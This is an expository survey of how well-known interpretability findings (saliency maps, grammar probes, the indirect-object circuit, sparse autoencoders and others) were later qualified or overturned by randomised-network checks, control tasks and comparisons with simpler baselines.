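# Common patterns in how interpretability findings were qualified or overturned

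## What interpretability claims say and how they come to be revised

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights set by a training procedure. People choose the procedure and the data, but nobody specifies what the finished network computes. Interpretability research tries to find that out by studying what the network's internal parts represent and what each part does. Claims about these are called interpretability findings, and later researchers have narrowed, reinterpreted or refuted many of the best-known ones.

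*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can spread one concept over many units. Modern work began around 2014 with pictures of what image classifiers respond to, which showed edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in later ones. Language models became the main subject after 2017. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in reverse engineering a network: researchers break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Researchers may revise a claim after a stricter test, or after discovering that the original researchers divided the network in the wrong places.

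### One sentence inside a network

Most of the field's vocabulary can be explained with one example, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made famous: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences built on this pattern, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

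The model splits the sentence into tokens, here roughly one per word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Twelve layers then add to those lists one after another. The numbers at any point inside the model are called activations. Changing "John" to "Peter" changes the activations but not the weights. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block (an MLP), which works on each position separately. Finally, the model converts the activations at the last position into a score for every possible next token. Researchers usually track the logit difference, which here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

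A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, trained to predict some property from activations. A researcher could take the activations at the final "to" from a few thousand such sentences, label each by whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and train a probe on them. If the probe predicts the label accurately for sentences left out of training, the name's position can be recovered from the activations.

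A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "this name has occurred before". A single neuron, one coordinate of that space, would be a more convenient unit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues still treat it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because neurons can come to respond to several concepts without it.

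Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for such directions without labels. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave it this form:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

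Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, a list of 512 numbers in the smallest model they studied. Each row $\mathbf{f}_i$ of the learned matrix $M$ is one dictionary direction, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathbf{c}$ holds one non-negative strength $c_i$ for each direction. The sum $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

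The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, weighted by the constant $\alpha$, and it pushes most of them to zero. The rows of $M$ have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Later versions use separate matrices for the two equations, and some replace the penalty with a hard limit on how many directions can be active.

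Neither term in the loss refers to meaning. People label the directions afterwards, or a language model does so by reading the texts on which each direction is active. Cunningham and colleagues scored such labels by having the model predict, from the label alone, where the direction would be active on other text. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual activity, and they ranged from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five directions in one dictionary.

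A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think performs one task. For the Mary sentence, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by intervening on the model. Ablation replaces an activation to remove its information. Setting the activation to zero is crude because later components may depend on its usual average value. Wang and colleagues instead replaced it with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about who is who.

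Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose a second sentence has Vanessa in Mary's place. A researcher runs the model on it, saves the output of one head, and inserts that output while the model processes the original sentence. If the prediction shifts from Mary towards Vanessa, the head was carrying something about the name. The usual score for a component $k$ is

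$$\Delta(k) = F(\text{patched run}) - F(\text{unpatched run})$$

where $F$ is a measure of the output such as the logit difference.

### How much a finding claims

These tools support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the activations contain some information, and a probe is enough to show this. But many probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions, and the network may use none of them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to models that encode linguistic properties their task never required.

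To claim that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change that information and observe the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates observed associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. An intervention also needs controls, because damaging a component that matters for fluent text in general will spoil the answer to nearly any question. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) summarises these distinctions as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used".

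A stronger claim specifies a component's function. Such claims are hard to establish, as Hu and colleagues illustrate with an example from neuroscience. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion of the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to the region's own function.

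*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a similar problem in language models with seven to eight billion parameters. In one model, ablating five attention heads cut the log-probability of correct answers to sums with clock times by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Probes could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this head had a role in time arithmetic.

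Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. A control patch from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the increase was not evidence that the head had transferred "add". The head was carrying the general context of the prompt. The full test covered only about eight of fifteen combinations of model and task, and Quirke does not rule out a portable "add" signal elsewhere in these networks.

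To claim the whole mechanism, researchers need to show that the chosen parts are both necessary and sufficient. Barez and colleagues define scores for a set of components $S$ along these lines:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{without } S}]}{\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{full}}]}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{only } S}]}{\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{full}}]}$$

$F$ is performance on the task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. For a complete mechanism both scores should be near 1.

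Even when a circuit scores highly, a different set of components might score as well. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in the Mary circuit, for example, other heads that normally do not copy the name began to do so. An ablation therefore understates what the name movers contribute in an undisturbed run. Wang and colleagues also reported that their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests. They had left the MLPs out of their analysis, but found that the model could not do the task at all once they ablated every MLP after the first layer.

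The broadest claim is that a finding holds in other models, and only repeating the work on them can support it. Wang and colleagues studied one small model with fifteen sentence templates. Barez and colleagues distinguish two things that might carry over to other models, the algorithm and the internal representation that implements it, and the evidence is better for the algorithm.

The order here is based on evidence rather than strict logic. For example, a component might matter in twenty models without being the whole mechanism in any of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states the same caveat about its own levels of claim.

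Authors often word a finding more strongly than their method allows. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and judged that 47% to 54% of the claims used language from a higher rung of Pearl's causal ladder than the method supported. Typical cases are "encodes" for a successful probe and "the circuit" for a successful patch. Language models did the coding and agreed only moderately, with individual models flagging between 34% and 66% of the claims. Joshi and colleagues also warn against reading the overall rate as a measure of reliability. Several groups have since replicated the results of one of the strongly worded papers in their sample.

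### Four outcomes

A later test can end in four ways.

- Overturned: the claim is false. Some saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision, turned out to be insensitive to the network's learned weights, so those maps cannot explain what it learned.
- Narrowed: the claim holds in fewer cases. Networks represent some concepts as single directions, but researchers have found others that do not fit the pattern.
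- Reinterpreted: the data stand but mean something else. Accurate probes for grammar remain accurate, and show that the information is readable without showing that the model uses it.
- Upheld: the claim survives. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithms of known circuits stayed fairly constant across training and model size, although the components that carried them out changed.

Some revisions fit more than one category. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper found both partly right and traced the conflict to methods that did not allow a comparison. The original claims could count as narrowed or as reinterpreted, depending largely on how broadly one states each of them. For example, a test can refute "this is the circuit" without refuting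 "these heads copy names".

### The episodes

| Finding | Year | Original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2013 | Gradients show which pixels an image classifier's decision depends on |
| Grammar probes | 2016–2019 | Activations encode parts of speech and sentence structure |
| Concept neurons | 2017 | Single units in image classifiers detect recognisable concepts |
| Feature visualisation | 2017 | Images optimised to excite a unit reveal what it detects |
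| Attention as explanation | 2019 | Attention weights show which words a prediction relies on |
| Induction heads | 2022 | Pairs of attention heads let a model continue patterns from its prompt |
| Causal tracing of facts | 2022 | Particular MLP layers store and retrieve facts |
| Indirect-object circuit | 2022 | 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small do most of the work of choosing "Mary" |
| Contrast-based probes | 2023 | A probe trained without labels can read what a model knows |
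| Modular addition | 2023 | A small transformer does clock-style addition with a Fourier transform |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | Dictionary directions are more interpretable than neurons |
| Sparse autoencoders at scale | 2024 | The same method recovers millions of meaningful features from a large model |
| Refusal direction | 2024 | One direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request |

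The table includes an episode if surveys of the field discussed the original claim and other researchers later tested it. Both conditions favour famous work. Someone with a few months for a replication will pick a claim that others build on, and an obscure paper may never be tested. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), for example, audits ten papers, including the one on the indirect-object circuit and two of the best-known sparse-autoencoder studies.

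Informal checks are harder to count because, as Lan and colleagues note, many replications and negative results exist only in forum posts, Discord servers and private correspondence. Joshi and colleagues searched citations, code repositories and forums for replications of the claims in their sample, but did not publish a replication rate. The proportion of overturned claims among these thirteen episodes is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate in interpretability research as a whole.

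## Tests on randomised networks and random components

In 2009, a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. An MRI analysis tests thousands of small volumes of tissue separately, and at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one in twenty will pass by chance. The researchers had not corrected for the number of tests.

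Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. This network cannot have learned anything about sentiment, yet some of the main directions along which its activations varied correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

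The correlations are weak, and Méloux and colleagues expect a standard correction for multiple comparisons to remove them, as it does for the salmon. The probe is a harder case because its accuracy may not be due to chance. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a probe may still detect "awful" or "superb". Comparing the probe's accuracy with random guessing therefore reveals little about what the network learned. It is better to compare it with the same probe's accuracy on other random networks.

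This gives a general test. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score of an explanation on the trained network, and $T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}$ the score that the same method achieves on the $b$-th of $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\{T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

This is roughly the proportion of random networks that do at least as well. With 100 random networks it cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099.

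The result depends on what the researcher randomises. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters at all. Randomising only the layers above the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers the model first assigns to each token) tests whether those layers add anything. A circuit is usually compared with a random circuit of the same size.

### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, $E(x) = \partial S / \partial x$, where $S$ is the score for a class and $x$ is the image. It gives the change in the score for a small change in each pixel. Gradient maps look speckled, and researchers have developed several variants:

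- Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures.
- GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over versions of the image running from blank to complete, and multiplies the result by the image.

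In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods by replacing the learned weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They started at the top layer and worked down in 17 steps until no learned weights remained, comparing the new map with the original at each step. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. Randomising each layer separately gave similar results.

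The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomised, and its absolute values still correlated with the original ones. But the correlation between signed values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, fell to zero almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of small images, such as handwritten digits, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks had learned no general relationship between a digit's shape and its label. Their gradient and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. Their guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a person could easily have accepted them as explanations.

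The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed why this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel in such a network depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even a network with random weights will outline an object.

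Two later papers objected to the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A good map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network that responds only to shapes might highlight it too. The two maps would then agree even if the method were sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, may have the same problem.

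Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which only part of the image is relevant to the label. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. The guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random network. Guided backpropagation passes the randomisation test on this task, so it is not insensitive to learned weights in general. The evidence consists mainly of example maps, although for this task they knew what a correct map should look like.

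Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test also rewards noise. One of the similarity scores in the original study, SSIM, multiplies a term for average brightness by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If a method produces unrelated noise each time, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in networks of this kind do resemble noise. When Binder and colleagues instead covered the most highly rated regions with blurred patches and measured the fall in the classifier's confidence, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient.

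Binder and colleagues also showed that partial randomisation can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. After one layer of such a network was randomised, its outputs still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly change. They conclude that the test can be used to check whether randomisation affects a method at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

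This does not explain why guided backpropagation gave the same map when every layer of Inception v3 was random. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation fits that result better, since random filters can still outline a single centred object. A narrower version of the original claim therefore still holds: on ordinary photographs, a clean guided backpropagation map is little evidence about what the network learned.

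### Control tasks for probes

Probes raise a related problem, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn a task by itself from almost any input that identifies the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by randomising the labels rather than the network. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. No linguistic knowledge helps with this. The probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They then defined

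$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe and the linear probe did equally well on the grammar task, but the large one did almost as well on a random version of it. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Using far fewer hidden units reliably helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not.

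Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. The accuracies in earlier studies remain valid, but they are weaker evidence about grammar than they had seemed.

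Low selectivity means that researchers cannot tell what the probe exploited, as Barez and colleagues put it, not that the information is missing. It can also mislead comparisons between different kinds of probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. This probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the false assumption that representations cannot encode anything about random labels. Each label depends on the word, and representations carry a great deal of information about words.

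Méloux and colleagues combined the two approaches by training probes on 100 randomised networks as well as on the trained one. Sentiment probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results did not differ significantly from those on the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, the results differed significantly only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available in the word embeddings.

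Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark claimed that language models represent the locations of places. A later test of this claim used Pythia-160m, a small open model. A linear probe on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through randomised layers. The trained model's final layers scored clearly higher, so the model does learn something about geography there, but the embeddings already contain much of the geographic information.

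Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 in a Llama model with eight billion parameters and 0.26 in a Qwen model with seven billion. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing scores 0.5.

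### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Much of the early evidence for SAEs was that people or language models could accurately label their dictionary directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this evidence depends on the model being studied having learned anything. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained word embeddings.

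A further control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, which removed the information about which token was which.

A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 directions per SAE. To score each label, the model judged whether it fitted the marked tokens in a text. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar. The gap between trained and randomised networks was larger in small models, which agrees with an earlier study by Anthropic researchers in which such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

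The directions themselves differed between trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues used the entropy of each direction's activity across tokens to measure how many distinct tokens activated it. In the trained models, this entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, and a typical direction responded to only one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'river'" is easy to write and verify, so it gets a high score without describing anything the network learned to compute.

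Random networks can inherit this structure from their input. Suppose that an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few active features, with strengths $\mathbf{z}$ that are mostly zero, plus some noise: $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Multiplying by any matrix of weights $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The same sparse strengths remain, but along new directions. An SAE that finds them has described the data correctly, and arguably also the simple computation a random network performs.

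The architecture may contribute too. Heap and colleagues passed structureless noise through a small random network and could represent its output almost as sparsely as they could for structured data. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a fork, may not correspond to rare patterns in the raw moves the way topics correspond to rare words.

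This result differs from the one for guided backpropagation, where the explanation stayed the same on a random network, which is direct evidence against the method. Here the explanations changed but the scores did not, so the test primarily discredits the scores. Heap and colleagues titled an earlier version of the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Their newer title presents the metrics as the problem, and they state that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones.

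### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. Before that, they ran a test in which they knew the right answer. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active directions. The usual measure of success is explained variance:

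$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. Korznikov and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest one in the learned dictionary.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions for every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about two thirds of the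 variance. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its advantage to the strict limit on directions per input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

Even for TopK, better reconstruction can come with less reliable features. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered this proportion from 0.645 to 0.497 for rare features. Rare features tend to be just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording can make them inactive.

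For real language models there is no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change. Training can only adjust when the SAE uses each one.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each direction are random and fixed. Training adjusts the thresholds and the directions themselves.
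- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The baselines were trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and given the usual tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts from a direction's label whether the direction will be active. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best direction identifies a concept such as sentiment. The editing test replaces some of the SAE's values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model changes the country while still getting the language right. In the paper's summary, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

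No single baseline achieved all of these. The scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show where the matches come from:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result came from the frozen decoder and the editing result from the soft-frozen decoder. Across layers, models and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gaps are often small, but "match" is too strong for many of the comparisons. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will correlate with almost any given concept.

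The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can move substantially towards a feature without reaching it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within reach of one of the decoder's 73,728 directions is below $10^{-315}$, but this does not rule out partial alignment. If a starting direction $\mathbf{w}$ and a feature $\mathbf{f}$ are perpendicular and both have length 1, the direction $0.8\mathbf{w} + 0.6\mathbf{f}$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces this similarity to about 0.31. Under that limit, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance does not depend on the looser limit.

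Some of the editing comparisons are weak evidence either way. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen JumpReLU baseline had an explained variance of zero and chance-level probing accuracy, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing can get about 0.5. The test is more informative at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where trained SAEs reach 0.72.

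Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs. That criticism also applies to one of their own conclusions. Frozen TopK SAEs also scored close to trained ones on real activations, and they infer from this that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the setting was simplified. But if these metrics don't measure whether an SAE has found the true features, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

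If a new SAE design clearly beat all three baselines, that would be better evidence that it had learned something. It would still be a modest achievement, since fully trained SAEs have performed worse than much simpler methods on several practical tasks.

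## Comparisons with simpler methods

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on SAE features to detect angry messages and gets an AUROC of 0.90, which means the probe scores the angry message higher in 90% of angry–calm pairs. Two other groups replicate the result. Then someone trains a logistic regression on the raw activations, using the same messages and labels, and gets 0.94.

A linear probe, which needs no dictionary, puts 6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10% for the SAE. The SAE measurement is still valid, but the comparison removes most of its value as evidence that SAEs are a good way to find emotions inside a network. The SAE's features may still be meaningful, and the probe may have detected swearing or exclamation marks rather than anger.

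The gap between the two methods' scores also has to be larger than chance could easily produce. With 50 angry and 50 calm messages in the test set, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, so the two methods might be equally good. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is below 0.01.

Sometimes nobody has compared an interpretability method with a simpler one. When researchers do make the comparison, they sometimes tune the simpler method less carefully than their own, or give labelled examples to only one method. An unfair comparison can favour either method.

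### Natural and synthetic images

Feature visualisation adjusts an image to excite a chosen unit in an image classifier as strongly as possible. Researchers used the resulting pictures to work out what units detect. A much simpler method is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the unit most.

Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic feature visualizations with a simpler alternative, natural images. They showed people images that strongly activated part of a network and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. They were significantly more accurate with natural images, as well as faster and more confident. The advantage held in most layers, for experts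 as well as laypeople.

Photographs might have an unfair advantage here, because the test images were photographs too. Defenders of synthetic images also claimed, more specifically, that these images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by asking people to predict how covering a patch of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. People who had seen synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had seen no visualisation. Simple alternatives helped about as much as the synthetic images did. The original claim therefore holds in a narrower form, that synthetic images carry information about a unit, though people can get at least as much from simpler pictures.

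### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had good reason to expect SAEs to help with probing. If one SAE feature represents "basketball player", a probe should need very few examples to find it, whereas a probe on the raw activations has to learn a direction with thousands of coordinates.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, at the last token of the text. They picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers, with ten settings each.

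If researchers try many probes and report whichever does best on the test set, the side with more entries has an advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who has to choose in advance. From a toolkit $Q$, the practitioner picks the method with the best AUROC on validation data, and only that method's test score counts:

$$m^*(Q) = \arg\max_{m \in Q} \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{val}}(m)$$

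$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(Q \cup \text{SAE})\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(Q)\big)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means adding SAE probes to the toolkit helps. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average $\Delta$ was slightly negative. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. When up to half the training labels were wrong, the validation data were also unreliable, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

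SAE probes often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature does not respond to the French phrase.

The study also shows how an under-tuned baseline can produce a positive result. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single biology-related dataset. Their probe used each feature's highest activation on any token in the prompt, which amounts to checking whether the feature was active anywhere. For the baseline, they likewise took the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations. A single coordinate usually means little by itself, so this combines values from different tokens into a vector that describes none of them.

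Kantamneni and colleagues tried whole-prompt SAE probes on 60 of their datasets. Compared with baselines that saw only the last token, the SAE win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a whole-prompt baseline better suited to raw activations:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines which tokens count most, and $\mathbf{v}$ determines what the probe extracts from them. With this baseline included, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

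Weak baselines may explain some of the disagreement between published studies. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that one favourable result for SAE classifiers came from a comparison with last-token baselines. They do not consider this conclusive, because the studies also differed in their models, data and ways of selecting features.

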